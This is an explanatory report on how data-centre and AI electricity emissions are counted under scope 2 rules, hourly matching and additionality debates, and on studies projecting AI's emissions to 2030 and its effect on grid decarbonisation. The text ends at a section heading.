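The Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol) calls emissions from purchased electricity, heat and cooling "scope 2". Its 2015 guidance requires companies to report these emissions in two ways. Location-based accounting applies the average carbon intensity of the grid where the company uses the power, while market-based accounting applies the carbon intensity of the power the company has bought through contracts and certificates (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*, 2026).

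The invented grid in the last section emits an average of 182 g per kWh with the data centre running. If every hour of the year is the same, the data centre uses 876 GWh and its location-based emissions are about 159,000 tonnes. If the company then buys 876,000 certificates from wind farms already on the grid, its market-based emissions fall to zero, but the gas plants still emit 350,000 tonnes a year more than they would without the data centre.

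Suppose the company instead signs a contract that gets new wind farms built, and they generate 876 GWh a year. If gas plants cut their output whenever the new farms run, emissions fall by the 350,000 tonnes that the data centre adds.

| What the company buys | Location-based (tonnes a year) | Market-based (tonnes a year) | Actual change in the grid's emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 159,000 | 159,000 | +350,000 |
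| Certificates from existing wind farms | 159,000 | 0 | +350,000 |
| Output of wind farms built because of its contract | 127,000 | 0 | 0 |

The market-based figure is zero for both kinds of purchase, even though one leaves the grid's emissions 350,000 tonnes higher and the other cancels the increase. The location-based figure falls slightly when the new wind farms open, but it falls for every customer on the grid, including those who paid nothing towards the wind farms.

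Market-based accounting also has to adjust the other customers' figures. Once the data centre has claimed 100 of the 600 clean MWh in an hour, the others have 500 MWh of clean power and 500 MWh from gas, and their rate rises from 182 to 200 g per kWh. This higher rate is called the residual mix. If the others keep using the grid average, as the current rules allow where no residual mix is available, 18 of the 200 tonnes emitted each hour go uncounted.

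### What the companies report

The gap between companies' location-based and market-based emissions has widened as data centres have grown. *Data-Center Power Has Quadrupled* (2026), by Clarity AI, a firm that supplies sustainability data to investors, followed a fixed group of software and data-centre companies that reported both figures each year from 2021 to 2024. The median company's market-based emissions were 41% below its location-based emissions in 2021 and 76% below in 2024. With that median gap, a company with 100,000 tonnes of location-based emissions would have reported 59,000 tonnes under the market-based method in 2021 and 24,000 in 2024.

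This median gives a small software firm the same weight as Microsoft, so it does not measure the industry's combined gap. It also cannot show how much of the gap is only an accounting difference, because paying for new wind farms widens the gap as much as buying certificates from old ones.

The largest companies' own reports show emissions rising under both methods. According to Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead*, Google's location-based emissions rose by 29% in 2025 and its market-based emissions by 18%. Microsoft's rose by 15% and 25%, and Meta's by 10% and 11% in 2024. Microsoft's market-based emissions might have grown faster because its clean-power purchases fell behind its electricity use. But Bisnow does not specify which categories of emissions these figures cover. If they include construction, which adds the same tonnage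 to both totals, the market-based total would grow by a larger percentage anyway because it is smaller.

Amazon's total emissions rose by 16% in 2025 and have risen by 58% since 2019, according to Clancy. In November 2026 the company set a new goal of cutting emissions per unit of electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030, but did not disclose the 2019 figure. Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, a research group that assesses companies' climate plans, objected that the goal does not require total emissions to fall. A 65% cut would leave Amazon's emissions from electricity unchanged if the company used about 2.9 times as much electricity as in 2019.

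Google reported matching its electricity use with clean energy each year. In the master's thesis *The Hidden Environmental Footprints of Large-Scale AI Training*, Choi (2026) tried to observe what power plants did while the company trained large models. Among coal plants whose output tends to follow demand, Choi compared those near Google's sites in Oklahoma and Iowa with similar plants electrically farther away. Emissions at the nearer plants rose by 105,000–160,000 tonnes per plant per month during the presumed training periods. Choi attributes 0.8 million tonnes to the Oklahoma training between November 2021 and February 2022.

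That estimate is far too large for the training alone. At 900 g per kWh, emitting 0.8 million tonnes from coal would take a constant draw of about 310 MW over the four months. Google's Oklahoma cluster had about 9,000 AI chips, so each would have had to draw 34 kW, but chips of that generation drew well under 1 kW. Choi also had to infer where and when Google trained the models. The thesis is right that matching a year's purchases to a year's consumption does not determine which plants run in a given hour, but most of the extra coal emissions must have had another cause.

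### Nearby, in the same hour and newly built

Critics of annual matching have proposed three tests, often called the three pillars, for a claim to use clean power. The plant must be near enough to deliver power to the buyer's grid, which stops a company in Massachusetts from claiming wind power in Texas. It must generate the power in the same hour that the buyer uses it, a requirement known as hourly matching. And it must be newly built, so that a buyer can't claim the output of a dam that has served other customers for decades.

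The same-hour test matters most for a data centre that buys solar power. Suppose the site uses 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day, and its solar farms generate 300 MWh an hour for eight hours, which also comes to 2,400 MWh. Under annual matching, all of the site's power counts as clean. With hourly matching, only the 100 MWh it uses in each of the eight sunny hours counts, or 33% of its total use. To raise that share, the company would have to add batteries, buy wind or nuclear power, or run fewer jobs at night.

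A score of 33% would not break the GHG Protocol's proposed rules. OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) explains that a company with 70% hourly coverage would report 70% and would have to apply the residual mix or a fossil-fuel rate to the rest.

The newness test is stricter when its age limit is shorter. EU rules adopted in 2023 for hydrogen made with renewable electricity require a plant that began operating within the previous three years. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, considered a limit of 15 years (SBTi, 2025). A wind farm that opened in 2012 could still have passed that test in 2026.

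### How clean is power that passes all three tests?

Power can pass all three tests and still leave emissions almost as high as if the buyer had ignored the tests. *Greenhouse Gases Resulting from Grid-Connected Electricity Demand* (Dunkle Werner and Levinson, 2025) examines what happens when buyers claim clean power from plants that developers were going to build anyway. It uses Cambium, a set of projections from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Cambium divides the country into 133 areas and projects, for every hour of a future year, how much power each type of plant will generate and how much emissions would rise if demand rose slightly.

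They first counted the power that would qualify, treating a plant as new if it had opened within two years of the electricity use. By this definition, new clean plants generate 337 TWh in 2030, or 7.2% of US electricity, even if no customer asks for clean power. Clean plants of all ages generate 63%, so the newness test excludes almost nine-tenths of the clean power that companies could otherwise claim.

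Next they estimated the emissions from a little extra demand in the places and hours where the qualifying power is available. They gave more weight to places and hours with more of it:

rate for qualifying demand = sum of (marginal rate × new clean generation) ÷ sum of new clean generation,

with both sums taken over every area and hour. For comparison, they calculated the same average using all generation as the weights.

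Suppose, for example, that two regions generate equal amounts of power, and extra demand causes emissions of 500 g per kWh in one and 1,000 g in the other. The unrestricted average is 750 g. If three-quarters of the new clean power is in the first region, the average for qualifying demand is 625 g, or 83% of the unrestricted average. It is lower only because more of the qualifying demand is in the region where extra demand causes less pollution.

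With the set of power plants fixed, the real projections for 2025 gave emissions per unit of electricity of 775 g for demand that passed the three tests and 774 g for unrestricted demand. In 2030 the figures were 530 g and 574 g, and by 2040 the rate for qualifying demand was 18% lower than for unrestricted demand. When the model could build plants in response to demand, the qualifying rate was 5–31% lower. Across all these cases, qualifying demand caused 69–100% of the emissions of unrestricted demand per unit of electricity.

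The reductions are small because, in the projections, the new wind and solar farms already generate all they can to meet the demand planners expected. When a data centre claims their output, the customers who would have used it need power from elsewhere. In the model, coal or gas plants served extra demand in 90% of area-hours in 2025.

### Why "new" does not mean "additional"

Clean power is additional if it would not have existed without the buyer. A plant's opening date is easy to check but doesn't show whether it would have opened anyway. Suppose a utility plans to buy the output of a wind farm under construction, and a data-centre company outbids it. The company can claim new wind power, generated nearby and in the same hour it is used. If the utility runs its gas plants more to replace the lost wind power, the grid's emissions rise as much as they would have without the contract.

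If the utility responds by ordering another wind farm, the data centre's contract has added clean power, but at a different site from the one named in the contract. An auditor can't establish this from the certificates and would have to judge what the developer, the utility and their lenders would have done without the company's money. Dunkle Werner and Levinson criticise some earlier research for treating "new" and "additional" as synonyms, because a study that assumes new plants are additional will always find that buying from them causes no emissions.

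Their own calculation assumes the opposite, that none of the qualifying power is additional. The 69–100% range therefore applies only while buyers want less qualifying power than developers would build anyway. Beyond that point, buyers who insist on clean power have to use less electricity or pay for more plants. Dunkle Werner and Levinson consider this the main way the three tests could help the climate.

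Steady demand would use up the supply of nearby, new, clean power much sooner than flexible demand. If buyers must run at full capacity for at least 75% of the year's hours, the qualifying supply in 2030 falls from 337 to 107 TWh. If they must run at full capacity in every hour, it falls to 7.5 TWh, enough for about 860 MW of constant demand, or fewer than nine 100 MW data centres. The paper cites a US government forecast that data centres' annual electricity use will grow by 45–95 TWh between 2027 and 2028. Data centres that wanted this kind of power around the clock would soon need someone to build more of it, or to build batteries, which the calculation leaves out.

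Data centres that matched only part of their use with clean power would take longer to exhaust the qualifying supply. A site that reports 33% from solar power can claim output from farms that would have opened anyway and leave its night-time use unmatched. Looser rules on distance and age would also enlarge the supply, since the paper's rules on both are stricter than most proposals. However, the projection assumes that US tax credits for clean power continue, and Bisnow reports that the federal government has withdrawn support for wind and solar. If developers build fewer plants without that support, buyers will exhaust the qualifying supply sooner, and each contract is more likely to determine whether a plant gets built.

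### The case for hourly matching

The modelling usually cited for hourly matching examined a much larger increase in demand. According to Dunkle Werner and Levinson, Ricks and co-authors (2023) simulated the western US grid in 2030 with GenX, a model that chooses which plants to build and run at the lowest cost. They added demand for clean power about equal to all current industrial electricity use. When buyers matched their use hour by hour, emissions did not rise in California or the Pacific Northwest, because the extra demand led to a large increase in clean supply. Elsewhere in the West, fossil plants met much of the demand that buyers could claim was clean.

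This is compatible with Dunkle Werner and Levinson's result. Small purchases can be met with clean power from plants that would have been built anyway, while purchases as large as those in the simulation use up that supply in some regions. Where many wind and solar farms are already planned, even very large buyers may find enough of them to claim. AI companies' demand is large and fairly constant, which favours hourly matching, but the benefit depends on whether they care enough about the claim to pay for extra plants.

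Supporters argue that hourly matching would also steer money towards batteries, nuclear plants and other sources that can supply power when the sun isn't shining. A buyer with an annual target has little reason to prefer them to another solar farm. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Fund backed the three tests in the debate over US hydrogen subsidies. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), another environmental group, hosts an open letter in favour of stricter rules for company reports. Google and Microsoft have piloted hourly matching, and *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes Google's use of certificates that track clean energy by the hour.

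### The case for counting avoided emissions

Under a rival approach, companies would buy clean power wherever it cuts emissions most. The invented data centre adds 350,000 tonnes a year by using 876 GWh from gas plants. A new solar farm that displaced coal power at 900 g per kWh would avoid the same amount by generating only 389 GWh, even if it were on another continent. WattTime, which supplies marginal emissions data, favours this approach. Its executive director, Gavin McCormick, told Trellis in *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* that it offers "cheap but more impactful options" than hourly matching.

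If the numbers are right, this approach cuts more emissions per dollar, because a tonne emitted in India has the same effect on the atmosphere as a tonne emitted in Virginia. But the solar farm must still be additional, and the company must estimate which plants would have run without it. Both the company and the developer gain if that estimate overstates the saving. The saving also shrinks as the other grid gets cleaner. If the solar farm displaces gas at 400 g per kWh in its tenth year, it avoids only 156,000 tonnes that year, while the data centre may still cause 350,000.

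Many companies want neither approach to be compulsory. They argue that annual matching with few limits on location keeps buying simple, attracts more buyers and so brings more money into renewable energy. Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric wrote to the GHG Protocol to oppose its stricter proposals, according to *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol That Tougher Scope 2 Reporting Rules Will Slow Corporate Energy Transition*. OneStop ESG reports a more specific objection from companies, that hourly and local requirements could add risk and cost to the long-term contracts that help developers finance new plants. This is a stronger argument for protecting new contracts than for continuing to credit certificates from old plants.

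### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The GHG Protocol has not settled the dispute. In July 2025 its standards board approved a proposal for public comment that would require large organisations to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour and to buy from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. It would not require those plants to be new. The board declined to put forward a separate proposal for routine reporting of marginal emissions and moved that work to another project, according to the GHG Protocol's *Summary of ISB Meeting* (2026).

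The consultation ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses. Only 22% of those who answered on hourly matching supported it, and among companies 12% did. Non-profit groups and academics were evenly divided. OneStop ESG reports that 30% supported the requirement that power be deliverable and 59% opposed it. Respondents chose whether to reply, and most came from companies, industry groups and consultancies. Many of the companies would report higher emissions under the new rules. The results are therefore better evidence of how hard the rules would be to introduce than of whether hourly matching works.

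In July 2026 the board considered separating the competing claims into two market-based figures. A supermajority of its members backed the idea in an informal poll, according to the GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) minutes. One figure would reflect the three tests, including newness, and the other would allow annual matching with broad or no geographical limits. The board asked a technical group to develop the idea and left open whether companies would have to report both figures. Worland (2026), in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard About*, described the question of who is responsible for each tonne as still unresolved in October.

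Under the wider plan, companies would report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their actions separately, without subtracting one from another. A company whose contract got the new wind farms built on the invented grid would report 127,000 tonnes of physical emissions, zero market-based emissions and 350,000 tonnes avoided. A company that bought certificates from existing wind farms would also report zero market-based emissions, but no avoided emissions. The reports would therefore show the difference between the two purchases, provided that someone checked the estimate of avoided emissions.

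The GHG Protocol (2026) now plans to publish a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization in the last quarter of 2028, after another public consultation in the second quarter of 2027. Until then, companies can keep using annual matching, but some will have to disclose more. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that new SBTi rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour. Hourly matching remains optional for now, according to Trellis.

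## Is the grid getting cleaner as fast as AI's demand is growing?

Power grids are getting cleaner, but AI's electricity use is growing several times faster than the grids' carbon intensity is falling. The IEA estimates that the average carbon intensity of the world's electricity fell by 3% in 2025 and forecasts a fall of 3.7% a year until 2030, from 435 to 360 g per kWh. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the electricity use of all data centres will roughly double over the same five years, and that of AI-focused data centres will triple.

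If demand grows by a fraction g each year and carbon intensity falls by a fraction d, emissions are multiplied each year by (1 + g) × (1 − d). They fall only if

d > g ÷ (1 + g).

If demand doubles in five years, it grows by about 15% a year, so carbon intensity would have to fall by 13% a year to keep emissions level. If demand triples, it grows by about 25% a year, and carbon intensity would have to fall by 20% a year. The steepest decline the IEA forecasts is around 13% a year, in the European Union. That would roughly offset a doubling of demand there, but not a tripling.

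AI is only one of several sources of new demand. Holder (2026) reports in BusinessGreen that the IEA expects emissions from the world's power plants to rise by about 1% in 2026 as people also buy more air conditioners, heat pumps and electric cars. World averages are a rough guide to AI's emissions because AI data centres cluster on a few grids. A better answer requires knowing where the data centres are and how quickly each of those grids is getting cleaner.

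### Finding the AI data centres

Xie and colleagues, led from Tsinghua University, tracked both trends site by site. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres from company websites, government and grid records, and other public documents. Operators rarely disclose whether a site mainly runs AI, so the team had to work out which ones did.

They examined 451 candidate sites and found clear public evidence of AI at 181. They left open whether the other sites ran AI, since an operator might have published nothing about it. They then trained a statistical model on features that the known AI sites tended to share, such as a large power supply, densely packed racks and liquid cooling. They turned the results into simple rules and tested the rules on companies the model had not seen. If 2% of the sites in a test have public evidence of AI, but 10% of those selected by a rule do, the rule finds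 known AI sites at five times the base rate.

All of a confirmed AI site's electricity counts as AI use, even if the site also runs ordinary business software, which makes the total too high. A borderline site gets a weight between zero and one, based on how often it still qualified as an AI site when the team repeated the classification 5,000 times with small random changes. This weight does not measure the share of the site's electricity that AI uses. The total omits AI sites that left no public trace, which makes it too low.

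The team estimated each site's electricity use by multiplying its power capacity by the hours in a year, then adjusting for average load, cooling, the chance that a planned site gets built, and the time it takes to fill with servers. A site that takes three years to fill is counted at a third of its eventual load in the year it opens. Some sites that open by 2030 will therefore not reach their full electricity use until after that year.

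### One set of plans on three grids

The inventory's AI capacity grows from 13.8 GW in 2024 to 48.5 GW in 2030, of which 35.3 GW is in the United States. Xie and colleagues combined this expansion with three possible paths for the world's grids. Under "current policies", governments keep to the measures already in place. In the second path they meet their pledges under the Paris climate agreement, and in the third the world is on course for net-zero emissions by 2050. For each path, three large computer models of the economy, energy and climate projected how much carbon intensity would change in each country. The team applied the middle result to the 2024 figure:

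carbon intensity in 2030 = carbon intensity in 2024 × projected ratio.

The data centres, their electricity use and their on-site power plants are the same on all three paths, so any difference between the results comes from the grid.

| Year and path | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Regions where emissions fall, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57.2 | 20.4 | – |
| 2030, current policies | about 250 | 68.7 | 6 |
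| 2030, Paris pledges | about 250 | 53.6 | 17 |
| 2030, net-zero path | about 250 | 48.3 | 32 |

Of the 80 regions, which are countries and US states, the six where emissions do not rise under current policies have less than 3% of the projected capacity. Moving from current policies to the net-zero path avoids 20.4 million tonnes of emissions in 2030, as much as all the AI sites in the inventory emitted in 2024. Emissions in 2030 on that path are still 2.4 times their 2024 level.

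Under current policies, AI's electricity use grows by about 28% a year between 2024 and 2030, while the average carbon intensity of electricity falls by a little over 4% a year, from 357 to 275 g per kWh. Carbon intensity would have to fall by about 22% a year to keep AI's emissions level. Even if AI's demand stopped growing in 2030 and carbon intensity kept falling at its 2024–2030 rate, emissions would not return to their 2024 level until the late 2050s.

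### The United States, step by step

The United States accounts for 73% of the projected emissions in 2030. The AI sites there used 38.0 TWh in 2024 and emitted 14.2 million tonnes, which is 374 g per kWh. In 2030, under current policies, they use 177.3 TWh and emit 50.1 million tonnes, or 283 g per kWh. Electricity use is multiplied by 4.67 and carbon intensity by 0.76, so emissions are multiplied by

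4.67 × 0.76 = 3.5.

The increase of 35.9 million tonnes can also be divided into two parts. Each part is the change in one factor multiplied by the average of the other factor's 2024 and 2030 values:

scale effect = 139.3 TWh × 328 g per kWh = +45.7 million tonnes

intensity effect = −91 g per kWh × 107.7 TWh = −9.8 million tonnes.

Cleaner electricity offsets about a fifth of the emissions added by growing AI demand. Offsetting all of them would require the sites' carbon intensity to fall to 80 g per kWh by 2030, close to the 86 g that Xie and colleagues project for AI sites in the United Kingdom.

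The intensity effect combines several changes. State grids get cleaner, which lowers carbon intensity. New sites open in different states from the old ones, which can raise or lower it. Some sites burn gas in their own power plants, which raises it where the grid is cleaner.

### Oregon, the Netherlands, Malaysia and Texas

The balance between demand growth and cleaner power varies greatly from place to place. The table shows each quantity in 2030 as a multiple of its 2024 level, under current policies.

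| Place | Electricity use | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | almost 2 | about 0.25 | about 0.5 |
| Netherlands | 1.67 | 0.71 | 1.19 |
| Malaysia | 8.1 | 0.79 | 6.4 |
| Texas | 8.8 | 0.91 | 8.0 |

Oregon is one of the few places where the grid is getting cleaner faster than AI's demand is growing. State law requires the electricity suppliers it covers to cut their emissions by 80% by 2030, and the AI sites' demand less than doubles. If the sites' demand grew as fast as in Texas, their emissions would more than double despite the cleaner grid.

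In Xie and colleagues' comparison of the Netherlands and Malaysia, emissions grow much faster in Malaysia, mostly because demand grows by 710% there and by 67% in the Netherlands. Carbon intensity falls at fairly similar rates, by 21% in Malaysia and 29% in the Netherlands. If Malaysia's grid improved as quickly as the Dutch one, emissions would still rise 5.8-fold, compared with 6.4-fold. Xie and colleagues say that the Dutch grid absorbs most of the growth in demand, while Malaysia's emissions rise almost in proportion to demand because its grid remains carbon-intensive. A carbon-intensive grid explains why each kilowatt-hour in Malaysia causes so many emissions, but not why emissions grow so much faster there.

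AI sites in the United Kingdom use 28 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, and their emissions rise 21-fold. The country has one of the cleanest grids among the main host countries, which helps keep the total to 0.7 million tonnes, about a tenth of China's 7.0 million.

In Texas, on-site gas plants cancel most of the benefit of a cleaner grid. AI sites there use 50.8 TWh in 2030. If the grid supplied all of this electricity at its 2024 carbon intensity, the sites would emit about 17 million tonnes. The projected 41.6% fall in the grid's carbon intensity would reduce this to 10 million. But the companies plan 5.3 GW of on-site generation, just over half of the AI capacity added in the state, and this brings emissions back up to 16 million tonnes.

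In the study, on-site plants supply 20% of US AI sites' electricity in 2030. Simple gas turbines generate 83% of this on-site power, and hydrogen fuel cells generate 10%. The turbines waste more heat than the combined-cycle plants that utilities usually run. The fuel cells release no CO2 where they run, but the study leaves out emissions from producing fuel, so its emissions total for on-site power would be too low if the hydrogen were made from natural gas.

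As the grid gets cleaner, replacing its power with on-site gas generation adds more carbon. On the net-zero path, this replacement in the United States accounts for 35% of global AI emissions, or about 17 million tonnes, which is more than AI sites in all other countries emit together. Without it, global emissions from AI sites would still reach about 31 million tonnes in 2030, roughly 50% more than in 2024, because demand would grow faster than the grid gets cleaner.

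### Growth or location?

*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) attributes about 97% of the projected growth in US data centres' carbon emissions between 2024 and 2030 to using more electricity, and 3% to building in places with dirtier power. These figures cover all US data centres, including those that don't run AI.

They used a commercial database of 5,105 data-centre campuses, including every project that companies had announced by March 2026 for opening by 2030. For each site they applied the short-run marginal emission rate of its region in 2023. They then calculated

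scale effect = change in total electricity × average emission rate of the sites

location effect = average total electricity × change in the sites' average emission rate.

In each line, "average" includes a simple average of the starting and final years. Suppose data centres use 100 TWh, split equally between one region at 400 g per kWh and another at 600 g, and emit 50 million tonnes. They grow to 400 TWh, with 40% in the cleaner region and 60% in the dirtier one, and emit 208 million tonnes. The average emission rate moves from 500 to 520 g per kWh, so

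scale effect = 300 TWh × 510 g per kWh = 153 million tonnes

location effect = 250 TWh × 20 g per kWh = 5 million tonnes.

Location accounts for only 3% of the increase, even though a tenth of the total load has shifted to the dirtier region. Almost any change in location would have a small effect compared with a quadrupling of total demand.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that policies to steer data centres towards cleaner places would do little to reduce their total emissions, but their calculation does not establish this. It compares planned locations with existing ones, and the electricity happens to be about equally dirty in both. In the example, putting all 400 TWh in the cleaner region would cut emissions by 23%, from 208 to 160 million tonnes. The marginal emission rates they used differ enough between regions for location to matter, with the lowest 39% below the highest.

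The 97% figure doesn't measure the effect of cleaner grids, because the paper keeps each region's emission rate at its 2023 level. The calculation also leaves out sites that switch to their own gas plants, so scale and location have to add up to 100%. In the US figures from Xie and colleagues, which allow carbon intensity to change, the scale effect is 127% of the net increase and the intensity effect is −27%. The two results are compatible, although one uses marginal emission rates and the other uses averages. In both, growth in electricity use is by far the largest reason for rising emissions.

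Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also report that emissions would rise 61-fold between 2024 and 2030 if companies built every announced project, which cannot be right. Location adds only 3% of the growth and the emission rates are fixed, so emissions cannot grow much faster than electricity use. They estimate that electricity use would rise ninefold, from 230 TWh in 2025 to 2,086 TWh in 2030. Even starting from 2023, when they put data centres at about 4% of US electricity, the increase is only about 14-fold. The 97% share does not depend on how many projects are built, provided that they are spread across the country in roughly the same way as those announced.

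### Why published totals differ

Estimates of the carbon footprint of "AI" or "data centres" range from about 14 to 170 million tonnes a year. They differ mainly because researchers count different buildings, countries and years.

| Study | What it counts | Period | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Implied intensity (g per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | AI sites, United States | 2024 | 38 | 14 | 374 |
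| Xie and colleagues | AI sites, world | 2024 | 57 | 20 | 357 |
| Xiao and colleagues | AI servers, United States | Yearly average, 2024–2030 | 174 | 27 | 154 |
| Guidi and colleagues | 403 hyperscale sites, United States | May 2024 to April 2025 | 82 | 45 | 545 |
| Gröger and Behrens | All data centres, United States | 2025 | 247 | 77 | 312 |
| Gröger and Behrens | All data centres, world | 2025 | 485 | 170 | 351 |

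The largest figure, 170 million tonnes, covers data centres in general, not just AI. It comes from *The Regional Climate Divide of Data Centers* (2026), a study by Germany's Öko-Institut for the campaign group Greenpeace. Gröger and Behrens combined a database of about 6,700 data centres with regional carbon intensities and scaled the electricity use to match the IEA's world total. Their figure is more than eight times Xie and colleagues' figure for AI sites, mainly because it covers more than eight times as much electricity. The carbon intensities are almost the same, at 351 and 357 g per kWh.

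The Cornell-led study *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) is often quoted for its estimate that AI servers in the United States will emit 24–44 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. That range is a yearly average for 2024–2030, not a forecast for 2030. In the central case, the seven-year total is about 187 million tonnes. The study estimates how many AI servers manufacturers could produce, given limited capacity for advanced chip packaging, and assumes that 53% would go to the United States.

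Xiao and colleagues' central case averages 27 million tonnes a year, which looks close to 32 million, the midpoint of Xie and colleagues' US figures for 2024 and 2030. But the inputs are very different. Xiao and colleagues estimate much higher electricity use, 174 TWh a year against a midpoint of 108 TWh, at about half the carbon intensity. Their grid model assumed that the clean-power tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 would continue. At 300 g per kWh, which is closer to the rates in the other studies, the same servers would emit 52 million tonnes a year.

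Xiao and colleagues also found that location matters much more than the 3% above might suggest. Placing servers only in the cleanest quarter of US locations cut their emissions by 49%, while using the dirtiest quarter raised them by 90%. By comparison, faster growth of renewable power cut emissions by only 15%, and slower growth raised them by only 20%. But companies could not easily move to the best locations, because doing so might add 74–178 TWh of demand in Texas, where all renewable plants together generated 139 TWh. Moving that much load to a clean grid would require many new plants, and the grid's current carbon intensity doesn't indicate which kinds companies would build.

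### How many of the plans will be built?

Uncertainty about demand affects projections of data-centre emissions more than uncertainty about the grid does. *Data Centers Carbon Emissions at Crossroads* (Maji, Hanafy and colleagues, July 2025) pairs several forecasts of data-centre demand with three grid paths. On the fastest path, carbon intensity falls in a straight line to zero by 2050, which makes it 23% lower in 2030 than in 2024. On the slowest, it does not fall. The US demand forecasts for the same period range from growth of about 20% to a fourfold increase.

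If demand grows as fast as the highest forecast and the grid gets cleaner at the slowest projected rate, the resulting US emissions in 2030 would be 4.1 times their 2024 level. The average across scenarios is 2.8 times using forecasts from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and 1.5 times using those from the Electric Power Research Institute. In the best case, emissions would fall by 8%, but only if demand grows by no more than about 20% in six years. That case already looks out of date, because data centres worldwide increased their electricity use by 17% in 2025.

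Projections based on databases of announced projects vary even more widely. Gröger and Behrens project that US data centres will use 537 TWh in 2030 if companies finish the sites now under construction, and 890 TWh if they also complete every announced project. The database used by Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues gives 2,086 TWh, nearly half of current US electricity use. They call this an outer bound, since many projects will fail to get permits or power. Companies may also announce several possible sites when they intend to build only one.

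Xie and colleagues discount planned sites by the chance that companies will complete them, which makes their projection more realistic. It still depends heavily on the four largest campuses, two in Texas and one each in Louisiana and Pennsylvania, which account for 10.1 GW of the 48.5 GW expected in 2030. However, the inventory cannot include sites that companies had not yet announced. Spencer and Singh expect AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh in 2030, almost twice the inventory's 250 TWh. At the inventory's carbon intensity, emissions would be about 128 million tonnes instead of 68.7 million.

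The team's range for 2030 under current policies, 60.8–73.9 million tonnes, is too narrow to use as a forecast because it leaves out uncertainty about which sites run AI and about the carbon intensity of the grid. It does cover uncertainty about when sites open, how fast they fill and how much power they draw.

### A grid that does not respond

Xie and colleagues took their grid paths from scenarios published in 2024, before the US government withdrew support for wind and solar power. Gröger and Behrens more pessimistically assumed that each US state's carbon intensity would stay constant until 2030. If the average for US AI sites stayed at its 2024 level of 374 g per kWh, the sites in the Tsinghua-led inventory would emit 66 million tonnes in 2030, compared with 50 million under current policies.

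Both studies are also limited in how they account for AI's effect on the grid. Xie and colleagues add 45 TWh of annual demand in Texas but assume the state's grid would get cleaner at the same rate without it. Demand on that scale may change which plants companies build or close. Xiao and colleagues included data-centre demand in their grid model, but they relied on the model's assumptions about which plants companies could build and at what cost.

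The Tsinghua-led study also uses average emission rates, so its figure of 68.7 million tonnes is the AI sites' share of the emissions expected in 2030, not how much AI raises them.

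## Does AI's demand speed up or slow down the decarbonisation of the grid?

AI's demand slows the fall in a grid's emissions unless it causes companies to build at least as much clean generation as it uses. In the United States it is likely to slow the fall until about 2030, because developers cannot add new plants quickly enough, so existing coal and gas plants will run more. The effect in the 2030s depends on fuel prices, the cost of clean technology and government policy. Published estimates of the effect range from 6% to 30% of power-sector emissions, largely because they use different baselines.

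### Two opposite effects

On the invented grid used earlier, clean plants supply 600 MWh in an hour, and gas plants supply 400 MWh and emit 160 tonnes. Suppose developers build wind farms that add 100 MWh. If demand stays the same, gas output falls to 300 MWh and emissions fall to 120 tonnes. If a data centre that uses 100 MWh opens at the same time, the added wind power meets the new demand instead of replacing gas, so the gas plants still generate 400 MWh and emit 160 tonnes.

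The data centre may also pay for clean plants that nobody would otherwise have built. If *a* is the additional clean electricity that results from each kilowatt-hour of AI's demand, then

extra fossil generation = AI's electricity use × (1 − *a*).

If AI's demand adds no clean generation, fossil plants supply all the electricity AI uses. If it adds 0.7 units of clean generation for every unit AI uses, fossil plants supply the remaining 30%. If it adds exactly one unit, fossil generation doesn't change. AI's demand reduces emissions below what they would have been without it only if it adds more than one unit of clean generation for every unit AI uses. That can happen if an AI company's early purchases make a new technology cheaper for everyone, or if a power line built for a data centre also lets other wind farms connect.

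A grid's carbon intensity can fall even while AI raises its emissions. If the data centre on the invented grid gets 70 MWh from new wind farms and 30 MWh from gas, carbon intensity falls from 160 to 156 g per kWh, but emissions rise from 160 to 172 tonnes. Whether AI appears to help or harm decarbonisation therefore depends on which measure is used, but the climate responds to the tonnes emitted.

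New demand can also keep old plants open by raising their income. PJM, Virginia's grid operator, pays power plants to be available at times of high demand. *Electricity Grid Impacts of Rising Demand from Data Centers and Cryptocurrency Mining* (Wade, Blackhurst and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price rose from $30 to $270 per megawatt-day in one auction, and that data centres and cryptocurrency mines were the suspected main cause. At the higher price, a 1,000 MW coal plant would earn about $99 million a year for being available, up from $11 million.

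The argument that AI speeds up decarbonisation rests mainly on AI companies' willingness to pay for clean power. Corporate buyers across all industries contracted for about 130 GW of clean capacity in the United States between 2014 and 2025. Google signed agreements for more than 22 GW between 2010 and 2024, including 8 GW in 2024. Some technology companies also pay above market prices for nuclear and geothermal projects that an ordinary utility would consider too risky. These purchases raise *a* only if the plants would not have opened without them.

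### Faster growth in the Rhodium Group's model

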